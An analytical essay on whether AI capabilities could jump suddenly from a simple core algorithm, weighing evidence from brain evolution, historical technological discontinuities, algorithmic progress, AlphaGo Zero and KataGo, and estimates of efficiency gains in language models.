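These estimates are rough, and independent changes can spread at the same time. But the estimates show that evolution had plenty of time for twenty innovations, even though it had too little to build a complicated new organ from scratch. The short evolutionary distance therefore rules out much less than it seems to.

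It isn't clear how much of the difference is due to size. Yudkowsky argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, the transition would have been much shorter. He also notes that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If an improvement let the brain do the same work on 19%, evolution could have shrunk the brain to save energy. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. On this account, our ancestors' brains improved through several changes that built on one another, which fits the many-improvements view better than the single-discovery view.

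The comparison also treats living chimpanzees as a stand-in for our common ancestor. A commenter on *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* suggested that the ancestor might have been smarter than today's chimpanzees. In that case, chimpanzees would have lost abilities and humans would have gained fewer than we think. Nobody in the discussion knew of any archaeological evidence for this.

### What evolution was selecting for

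AI Impacts objects that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for skill at science or engineering. It thinks it is quite unclear whether people are disproportionately better at what evolution did select for than earlier hominids were. The enormous gap we see today may appear only because we measure abilities that evolution wasn't improving. Someone trying to design good engineers could probably make one with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was somewhat worse than a person, and progress from there would be gradual.

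Byrnes uses the same fact to support his own view. Farming and rocket science have no direct connection to life on the African savannah, so he thinks people must have learned them with a very general ability. This seems right, but it is compatible with the objection, because a general ability can improve gradually. The fact that people have one doesn't show that it appeared suddenly, or that AI's version will.

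### Language and culture

Inventing rockets took the work of many people. People have language and writing, and they far outnumber chimpanzees. Yudkowsky points out that the more of our success we attribute to these advantages, the less we can attribute to a better brain.

A small improvement in learning can make culture much more useful. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives an example based on experiments by Lewis and Laland. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes at about the tenth person on average. At 95% it comes at about the twentieth, so skills last twice as long and people have more time to build on them. A species whose memory or social skills improved slightly could start accumulating knowledge much faster without any new learning algorithm. The essay also mentions that culture may have become more useful because people lived in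 larger groups.

Culture also passes on learning that genes can't. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Even if only one in 10,000 of these updates reached the next generation, culture would pass on about 120,000 of them in the time the genome gets one round of selection. The number of updates is a crude measure of knowledge, but the difference is large enough to explain how people could change so quickly with nearly the same brains.

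Brains still had to reach a certain level first. Yudkowsky reports the counterargument that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly between brains for a million years. He accepts that language may have been a one-time threshold, but doubts that people are 99% of the way across it, since they can't copy complete skills as an AI could.

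Culture weakens the argument that human achievements are evidence of a powerful algorithm in each brain, but it gives much less reason to expect that a brain-like AI would develop slowly. An AI that learned as well as a person could start by reading the written knowledge that people took thousands of years to accumulate.

### Twenty parts that each helped

If the brain does combine 20 innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared, because evolution keeps only small changes that help immediately. But a part of the finished brain might not be useful alone, as a footnote by Yudkowsky explains. Suppose that part A helps by itself, B helps only when A is present, and C helps only with both. Evolution can add them in that order. Then a new version of A appears that works better but depends on B and C. Once it replaces the old version, removing any of the three parts stops the machine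 from working, even though every step was an improvement.

So researchers who copy the modern brain piece by piece could have nothing useful until they finish, just as a partly copied steam engine would be useless. But even they may find substitutes for missing parts, since language models already do a great deal without copying the brain.

If one innovation accounts for most of the value, the ability to accumulate culture is a plausible candidate, because many earlier improvements could have led up to it without much visible effect. But if that ability was a threshold our ancestors crossed through several small improvements combined, it didn't necessarily require a single new algorithm.

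A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that rats may already have all the fundamental insights. Evolution had to supply a larger brain with blood and keep it from getting cancer to get from rats to people, while a researcher could just change a number in a program and buy more chips. If so, very little work would remain after someone built a good artificial rat brain. The main evidence against this is Yudkowsky's argument that our ancestors needed better algorithms as well as larger brains. His argument isn't conclusive, because the difficulty of giving birth to babies with large heads might also have slowed the growth of the brain. Yudkowsky doubts that this limit was strict, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people.

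### Finding the algorithm and finishing it

Most of this evidence is about whether the brain's algorithm is simple. It suggests that the design is much simpler than an adult brain but may still contain dozens or hundreds of important ideas. It is weaker evidence about how hard the algorithm is to find.

Yudkowsky thinks intelligence shouldn't be extremely hard for engineers to build, because evolution produced it despite being a poor designer, and engineers can plan ahead. In his example, even a gene with a 3% advantage disappears 94% of the time. Evolution also almost never produces some designs that people find easy, such as the freely rotating wheel, because there are few useful intermediate steps.

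Human intelligence might, however, have evolved by luck. Even if intelligence hardly ever evolves, anyone who wonders about it must live on a planet where it did. Yudkowsky compares this to a crowd of people who each have five hours to pick five locks, when every lock usually takes longer than that. The few who succeed will have opened all five quickly, and you can't tell from their times which lock was hardest. He thinks the step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to people was too short to be one of the very hard steps, but an earlier one could have been.

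The human search for the algorithm has been less encouraging. Byrnes says that there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations based on them are still toys with no practical use after decades of work and billions of dollars. He doesn't think this shows that the answer is complicated, because people were also confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others found a simple, elegant framework. His point about simplicity is fair, but his example also shows that a simple answer can take decades to find.

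Evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, than to get from there to modern humans. Yudkowsky would therefore be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to build the AI equivalent of *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to match modern humans. He allows for an exception if they reach the earlier level by a method that doesn't carry over to the rest, as chess programs beat people at chess without becoming good at anything else.

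This is a reasonable argument that the last stretch was short, but a short stretch of evolution could still be a lot of work for people. *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.8 million years ago, and the time since then is less than 0.4% of the past 500 million years. If researchers needed 100,000 person-years to reach the equivalent of *Homo erectus*, the same proportions would leave about 360 person-years of work, twelve times the top of Byrnes's range. The 100,000 is only an illustration, and the steps that are hard for engineers may well differ from those that were hard for evolution.

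## What past inventions and algorithms show

The brain is a single case, and nobody watched it develop. The history of technology has many more cases, with recorded dates and measurements. If simple ideas have often caused large jumps in technology, a simple learning algorithm might well cause one in AI.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts spent several years looking for sudden jumps in technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, a hundred years' worth of progress has arrived in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a jump of at least 10 years as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier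 trend was clear enough that the new point obviously broke it.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers asked the public for likely examples and offered a bounty for good ones. They found 88 jumps of ten or more years' progress, but only 20 were robust. Ten events caused all the jumps that were both large and robust, and the paper describes how each came about.

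| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | How it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Egypt began building colossal stone monuments |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | An engineer decided to build a ship about five times as heavy as any before |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships, for about a month |
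| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A lasting cable followed several failures |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany gave up accuracy and payload for range |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes could finally fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | A new theory of design allowed a much thinner bridge |
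| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 | Physicists learned to use nuclear fission |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets could finally fly far enough |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 | Researchers explored a new class of materials |

Few of these look like a simple idea that suddenly paid off. The *Great Eastern* was in a sense a simple idea, but it lost money for years and its owners ended up using it to lay telegraph cable. The Paris Gun may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted such an inaccurate weapon.

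The 1919 transatlantic flight is a better parallel for AI. The first aeroplane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But planes couldn't fly that far, so they got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, and all that progress showed up in the record at once when their range reached about 1,600 miles. Byrnes expects something similar from brain-like AI, which would improve in obscurity until it could do something language models can't. But early aircraft weren't obscure, and a lot of engineering went into them before the crossing. Grace thinks someone following the trends could have predicted the similar jump that came with missiles.

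The superconductors come closest to the simple-core view. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below some temperature, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled this out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit. The next year another ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125. So one unexpected discovery led to very large gains within two years, much as Byrnes expects. The nuclear bomb also depended on a new discovery, but building it took a project that cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

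### What the count is worth

Of the trends, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. This overstates the share for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for trends that might contain one. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, another researcher looked at 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

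The trends AI Impacts studied had on average one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of a jump within 25 years, the far end of Byrnes's guess for when the new method will arrive, would be about 2.5%. But nine of the ten events happened after 1850, so the rate for modern technology is probably higher. AI Impacts (2019) also doesn't count it as a jump when a trend stalls for a century and then catches up all at once, so a field that had been stuck for decades could advance very quickly without appearing in the results.

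Jumps were much more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures, averaging 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7, including jumps that weren't robust. This fits Christiano's argument that large, easy gains are rare where many people compete for them. Even nuclear weapons, which were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, weren't clearly a cheaper way to blow things up.

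Some famous inventions caused no clear jump in progress. Penicillin didn't put the fall in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its trend, partly because the previous drug already worked, though it was horrible to take. AlexNet, which did much to start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its contest. That trend rests on just two earlier years of results, so this isn't strong evidence. Still, even if deep learning is the simple core of intelligence, its best-known early success looked fairly ordinary on the measure researchers were using.

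The progress that follows a jump may matter more than the jump itself. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, people who see a sudden advance should expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old trend.

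### The verdict on "one algorithm"

AI Impacts had already considered whether AI would be an exception. *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, February 2018) introduced AI Impacts' list of arguments for a jump, including that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm. AI Impacts found this argument weak, mainly because large jumps are so rare. It added that if deep learning is already that algorithm, the remaining work is mostly getting enough hardware, which would normally mean gradual progress.

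The group said it would find the argument compelling if there were a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if it also turned out that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps, which earlier searches had missed.

Neither condition has clearly been met. The genome leaves room for hundreds of important ideas in the brain's design, and the 2020 study didn't sort its cases by simplicity. Grace listed as an open question whether jumps come more from insights than from "turning known cranks of progress". But the verdict also relied on jumps being extremely rare, and in 2018 the group had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years' progress. By 2020 it had found 15 events with robust jumps of that size, and Grace wrote that they were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The case against the argument is therefore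 somewhat weaker than in 2018.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. His counterexamples include Bitcoin and the "torpedo bat", an unusually shaped baseball bat that became popular in 2025. These show that people can overlook a simple, valuable idea for years, but a handful of examples can't show how often this happens.

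### How algorithms improve

Algorithms are a closer comparison than ships and bridges. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) collects every problem discussed in 57 textbooks and traces the methods for solving each one through more than 1,137 research papers. This produced 113 families of algorithms, such as the different ways of sorting a list by comparing its items.

They measured how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Sorting a list of n items takes roughly n² steps with a simple method such as bubble sort, which keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort, which sorts small pieces and then combines them, takes roughly n log n. For a thousand items, merge sort needs about a hundredth as many steps, and for a million, about a 50,000th. Like some improvements to language models, a better sorting method helps more at a larger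 scale.

Sherry and Thompson found that about half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. In most of that 14%, the first method took too many steps to be practical on any problem of reasonable size, and a later one made large problems manageable. For problems with a million items, 30% of the families improved faster than computer hardware did. The typical family improved by 15% a year at that size and by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items.

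The progress came in "large, but infrequent" steps. Algorithm families averaged only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm. One example is arranging n stored items so that a computer can find them with as few comparisons as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut this to roughly n³ steps, and Hu and Tucker cut it to n log n in the same year. No exact method since then has been faster.

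That looks like a good precedent for the simple-core view partly because the method of counting favours it. Sherry and Thompson counted an improvement only if it changed how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A version that always runs five times faster doesn't count, so a programmer could find many such savings and none would appear in the data. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a test in which three simple loops in Python took over two minutes to multiply two grids of numbers, each a thousand by a thousand. A standard software library did the same job in about 40 milliseconds, more than 3,000 times faster, and only part of the difference came from the library's faster programming language.

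The half of problems that barely improved is also hard to interpret. Some first attempts may already have been the best possible, which would support the quick-ceiling view. Other problems may be too hard or may have attracted little interest. Improvements have also become rarer since the 1970s, perhaps because the easy ones had already been found or because researchers had moved on to approximate methods.

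### Smoother progress in working programs

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examines how well programs performed in practice at logic puzzles, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems such as staff scheduling, and machine learning. Grace used contest results where she could, because reports written afterwards tend to cover the problems that improved most. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware, and the progress was fairly smooth over periods of years.

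Progress varied around these averages. Programs for solving logic puzzles improved by 5–15% a year in recent contests, but the gains on individual puzzles varied widely. One kind of planning program doubled in speed every year, though Grace notes that people had pointed it out because it improved so much.

These results don't contradict Sherry and Thompson's. A new idea may appear on paper in one step, but programmers need time to make it work well, and a sudden improvement in one idea won't suddenly improve a whole program that uses many. For AI, the smoother record is probably the better guide, since people will use working programs.

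Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests a reason why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates. There may always be many decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on the computers of the day. Better computers let researchers try more of them. If he is right, extra researchers achieve little without extra hardware, as the quick-ceiling view predicts.

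Grace wanted to know how much improvement one year of an intelligent person's time produces, but found that effort is much harder to measure than results. Sherry and Thompson didn't count labour either, so neither study can directly test Byrnes's figure of 0–30 person-years.

### Christiano's claim and the example of sorting

Christiano said that for most algorithmic problems, people find a pretty good algorithm quite quickly and progress is slow after that. He guessed that about 10% of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and the rest from fairly smooth improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. If an algorithm became a million times faster, the jumps would account for a factor of about 4 and the smooth improvements for a factor of about 250,000. He added that his knowledge of the field wasn't deep.

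AI Impacts' figure for technology in general is similar. Large, robust jumps made up 16% of progress on a logarithmic scale, in trends that people had picked partly because they looked jumpy. Christiano may have meant something different by a big jump than AI Impacts did, so the agreement may be partly luck.

Sorting supports Christiano's claim that a good method comes quickly, although the person he was talking to offered it as a counterexample because merge sort is so much faster than bubble sort. John von Neumann wrote down a merge sort in 1945, the same year that the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse wrote down a slower method. Clerks had already used radix sorting, another fast method, with the help of machines on the 1890 US census. So people had good sorting methods about as soon as they had electronic computers to run them on.

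The objector accepted that performance improves more smoothly than ideas do, because turning an idea into performance takes money and work. He asked whether powerful AI would depend on an idea that soon leads to a fairly good version. The history of algorithms suggests that ideas often do this for well-defined problems. It is less clear that a "fairly good" version of general intelligence would be far beyond human ability, as Byrnes expects.

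### From skilled to superhuman at Go

In chess and Go, we can measure the gap between skilled and superhuman play with Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above another should win about three games in four.

According to Grace, chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and about half of that gain came from hardware. AI Impacts found that the best chess program's rating never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018.

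AlphaGo Zero improved far more quickly. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the AI company DeepMind trained it from scratch. At each move, a neural network suggested promising continuations, and a search looked ahead to find a better move than the network's first choice. The network then learned to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. This made the next search stronger, so the program kept learning from an improved version of itself.

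After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. In his comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt reads the training curve as rising from about 2,400 Elo points at hour 15, around the level of the world's thousandth-best player, to about 4,000 at hour 40, somewhat above the best. That is a gain of 1,600 points in 25 hours. Elo ratings for chess and Go aren't strictly comparable.

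Byrnes's analogy between brain-like AI and AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, depends on this climb being short. Greenblatt agrees that it looks short on the curve but thinks it was longer than it looks. Forty hours of training use only 2.7 times as much computation as fifteen hours, but DeepMind had chosen the network and the training schedule to suit the whole run. Someone who wanted only a skilled player could have trained a smaller network with less computation.

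Greenblatt therefore estimates how much computation it takes to reach each level with a network suited to that level. Suppose a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median player, and strongly superhuman play is 7.5 above. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out a group is.) Greenblatt thinks each tenfold increase in computation raised AlphaZero's skill by roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations. If the gain was 3, closing the gap of 5.5 standard deviations takes 10^(5.5/3), or about 70, times more computation. His own range is 30 to 300 times.

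For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation by the time it matches the best people. If that rate held throughout, the whole climb would take nearly 40,000 times more computation. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) supports the idea of a steady climb. In experiments with AlphaZero on the board game Hex, the computation needed grew exponentially with playing strength, so each further gain in rating multiplied the amount required.

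Needing 300 times more computation would hardly stop Byrnes's small team, though. His estimates imply that a training run for human-level AI would cost $13,000, so one with 300 times more computation would cost about $4 million. The extra computation also isn't human labour, and no one intervened in AlphaGo Zero's training once it had started.

### The work behind AlphaGo Zero

Byrnes's figure covers the labour that comes before the final training run, and we can put a rough upper limit on that labour for Go. The first AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015. DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero two years later, in a paper with 17 authors. If all 17 had worked on nothing else for those two years, they would have put in 34 person-years, close to the top of Byrnes's range. This total leaves out other staff, including the engineers who built Google's chips, but many of the authors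 were probably also doing other work.

Some of the gains came from simple changes. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and that using one network instead of two added around another 600. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky argues that results like these support his side of the debate with Hanson. He stresses that the new program was much simpler than the old one and learned without human games. Hanson replied that one capable system with a simple design is little evidence about how complex a broadly capable system has to be.

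Go also differs from many of the tasks that general intelligence must handle. Its rules fit on a page, and a computer can always determine who won. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, but an AI learning to run a company could not get that much practice so quickly by starting real companies.

Progress in Go programs before AlphaGo was also more gradual than AlphaGo's fame suggests. For three decades, the programs had improved by about one stone a year (stones measure the head start a weaker player needs for an even game). By 2012 they played as well as strong amateurs, and about four years later the first AlphaGo was about four or five stones better. That is close to the old trend, and about one of those stones came from greater computing power. The most unusual progress came afterwards, when DeepMind used far more computation and then found a better way to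 train.

DeepMind also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games. It played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. Imitating people helped early on, as Greenblatt expects, but led to a lower limit, as Byrnes expects.

### Later savings in both games

AlphaGo Zero was far from the most efficient program possible. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researcher Eric Jang says that KataGo, a 2020 program, cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Jane Street's *Accelerating self play learning in Go* that it began as a personal project outside his job at a trading firm. He couldn't afford the thousands of chips that AlphaZero had used, so he had a good reason to look for ways to use less computation.

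The first version of the method worked but wasn't near the ceiling, since a 40-fold saving followed within about three years. But one person started KataGo in his spare time, which suggests that large savings don't always take thousands of person-years. KataGo fits a version of the quick-ceiling view in which people find most of the easy savings within a few years and with little labour.

Chess fits that view less well. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a programmer compared versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. The computation needed therefore halved about every 19 months, not much slower than the rate Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition, even though computer chess was already decades old. Stockfish added a small neural network in 2020,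 which someone might count as a new method. But if a change of that size is enough to raise the limit on further improvement, developers can keep finding large reductions in computation for a long time.

### Matrix multiplication reaches its limit

Multiplying two grids of numbers, or matrices, is one of the most common operations in computing and makes up much of the work in training a neural network. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n grids. Over several decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25.

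For grids of 10,000 by 10,000, the full reduction from 3 to 2.25 would give a factor of 1,000 if nothing else changed. The earlier decades of work account for a factor of about 330, and the last step for another factor of 3. The limit is known exactly in this case, and people worked for more than half a century before an AI reached it. This counts against the idea that people always get close to the best method soon.

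But the theoretical limit has had little effect on practice. Sherry and Thompson mention that a famous 1990 method and its successors apparently had no working implementations, because they have so much fixed overhead that they would be faster only on impractically large problems. They wrote before the 2026 result, but a better exponent alone doesn't make a method practical. For grids of a thousand by a thousand, even an exponent of 2.25 would reduce the work by a factor of only about 180, while the ordinary software library was over 3,000 times faster than simple loops. People had found most of the useful savings through careful programming while the best exponent was still unknown.

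### The Riemann hypothesis and the length of a proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes compared to the undiscovered algorithm, has now been solved. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof as correct the next day, in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

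The code's seventeen million lines don't prove that the proof is complicated, because Alpöge had made the code long partly as a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he wrote that it was "full of garbage" and that the argument might become much simpler. Five days after the first release, a 76,000-line version appeared, less than half a percent of the original length.

The length of a proof only sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. The first version showed that 17 million lines were enough, and the second that 76,000 were. We can't tell from either version whether a much shorter proof exists.

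Lines of Lean are also a poor measure of how many ideas a proof contains, because the code must spell out steps that a mathematician would skip. Anthropic's mostly machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes about 13 million lines, but specialists can follow the outline of the argument. Mathematicians have understood the theorem's proof since the 1990s, and the papers that completed it run to about 130 pages, though they rely on much earlier work.

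Nobody had such an outline for the Riemann hypothesis when the proof came out. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, said that no human understood the proof yet. People will find out whether it is elegant, as Byrnes thought it might be, only as they work out its main ideas.

How Alpöge and Claude found the proof is more informative. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), they began serious work on October 6 and made the breakthrough on November 15, when they combined several existing methods. If that account is right, many of the necessary pieces already existed and nobody had put them together, which resembles the missing gear from the debate about AI. But generations of mathematicians had made those pieces, so the final six weeks were a tiny part of the total work.

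The result also shows how little warning there can be. In August, Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though Anthropic reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem, raising the share of a certain set of points known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. About three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

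## Language models: many ideas or a few

Language models are a more direct test of the three views than bridges or board games. The many-improvements view has a very strong precedent if their progress came from thousands of small efficiency gains, but it loses its main example if that progress came from one or two ideas and ever larger computers.

Controlled experiments have found far smaller savings in computing power than the records of past models suggest, probably because a few ideas became more valuable as computers grew.

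### What the records of past models suggest

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's size, the amount of text it had learned from and its loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. They started from a formula that other researchers had found for Transformers:

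L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers choose to fit the data. A larger model or more text lowers the loss, but each doubling helps less than the one before.

To account for better methods, Ho and colleagues assumed that parameters and text become more effective by a constant factor every year. A model might then perform like one from the year before with, say, twice as many parameters. They looked for the yearly factors that best fit the 231 models. They estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

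Ho and colleagues put the total saving in compute over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 at about 22,000×. Training compute grew about a million times over the same period, so larger computers contributed more than better methods did. Later papers usually quote the saving for 2012 to 2023 instead. The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation, as Ho and colleagues never observed a saving of even 10,000× in their data. They also warned that some methods may help only at certain scales.

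At first sight, their results favour the many-improvements view. They estimated that switching to the Transformer gave a 7.2× gain, about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, a 100× gain counts as twice a 10× gain because it takes two tenfold steps. Other changes would have to supply the remaining 3,000× or so.

But their method could hardly have produced any other result. They assumed that a Transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so their estimate of its gain barely changes, from 6.6× at 10^22 operations to 7.2× at 10^25. If the Transformer's advantage really grew as developers built larger models, that growth would have appeared in their results as progress over time, as though people had kept finding new methods. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents α and β change over time. These fitted nearly as well, so we can't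 tell from the records alone which kind of formula is right.

### Why the estimates differ so widely

Most later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on tests such as mathematics and coding problems instead of loss. Different models take different tests, so they placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, much as a chess website can rate both players and puzzles from which players solve which puzzles. The researcher Aaron Scher measured how quickly other developers catch up, by tracking the least training compute anyone later needs to match a level of ability that a leading model has reached. Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, collected the results in Epoch AI's essay on software progress and added his own best guess.

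| Estimate | Yearly saving in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), loss only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), test scores | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, catching up with the leaders | 16× (20× after weighing other evidence) | 2× to 200× |
| Anson Ho's own guess for Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× |

These differences compound quickly. After five years, 3× a year comes to about 240×, while 16× a year comes to about a million.

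The estimates don't all measure the same kind of progress. The 2024 paper covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Test scores also reflect some of the gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers train the model on problems, instructions and people's ratings. Developers can train specifically for well-known tests too, which makes progress look faster than it is.

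Small samples cause some of the spread. A simple way to estimate progress is to pick a score, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and draw a line through the points. The estimate can depend heavily on which score the researcher picks. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the training compute needed to sort photographs with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, which is about 3× a year. At 88% accuracy it halved every 0.67 months, or roughly 250,000× a year.

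Comparing a single pair of models can produce even stranger results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. OpenAI was probably just more efficient than xAI. Scher's method had a similar problem. It gave a saving of 30,000× a year at one level of ability, so the median is more informative than the average.

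Scher's figure also measures catching up, which is easier than invention. Developers who are catching up already know that the goal is possible. They can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The estimate is useful for predicting how soon a dangerous ability will become cheap to build, but it is weak evidence about how many ideas the leaders needed.

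Whitfill pointed out another weakness of estimates from past models in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Companies decide how much data to use after they have seen how good their methods are. Suppose Anthropic has much better methods than xAI and can release the leading model with a modest amount of data, while xAI uses a massive amount and still comes second. Someone who compares the two models without knowing about the methods will conclude that extra data hardly helps. They will then credit too much of the improvement over the years to better methods and too little to the growth in data.

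Whitfill's evidence is the exponent β, which measures how much extra text helps. Experiments that hold the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from past models. Ho and colleagues calculated the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement by β, so if their β is nine times too small, their rate is nine times too high on a log scale. If this correction applied to all of the progress, it would reduce 3× a year to about 1.13×, and the total of 22,000× to about 3×.

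A total of 3× is too low, since controlled experiments have found larger savings even in tiny models. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and accepts that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. One reason is probably that Ho and colleagues' preferred formula leaves out E, the unavoidable loss. This omission makes data look less helpful than it is, but it also shrinks the apparent yearly improvement in the same proportion. Dividing the yearly improvement by the apparent benefit of data can therefore still give roughly the right rate.

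If the companies with the most data also have the best methods, the records will instead make progress look too slow. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on how the choice of data was related to the quality of the methods. Anson Ho accepted that the objection might be devastating for his 2024 estimate. Running experiments is one way to avoid this problem, because the researcher chooses both the method and the amount of compute.

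### Taking a modern design apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one.

| Modern component | What it is for | Gain over the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after it | Keeping the numbers inside the network in a manageable range | 1.87× |
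| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Deciding how to adjust the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Representing the order of the words | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | Turning an artificial neuron's input into its output | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Shrinking the adjustments as training goes on | Under 1.05× |

These are the small savings the many-improvements view refers to. Other researchers have found different savings for some components, and estimates for rotary encoding range from 10% to 70%. But none of the components in the table doubled efficiency.

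The savings also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by reversing four of the changes made since 2017 at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

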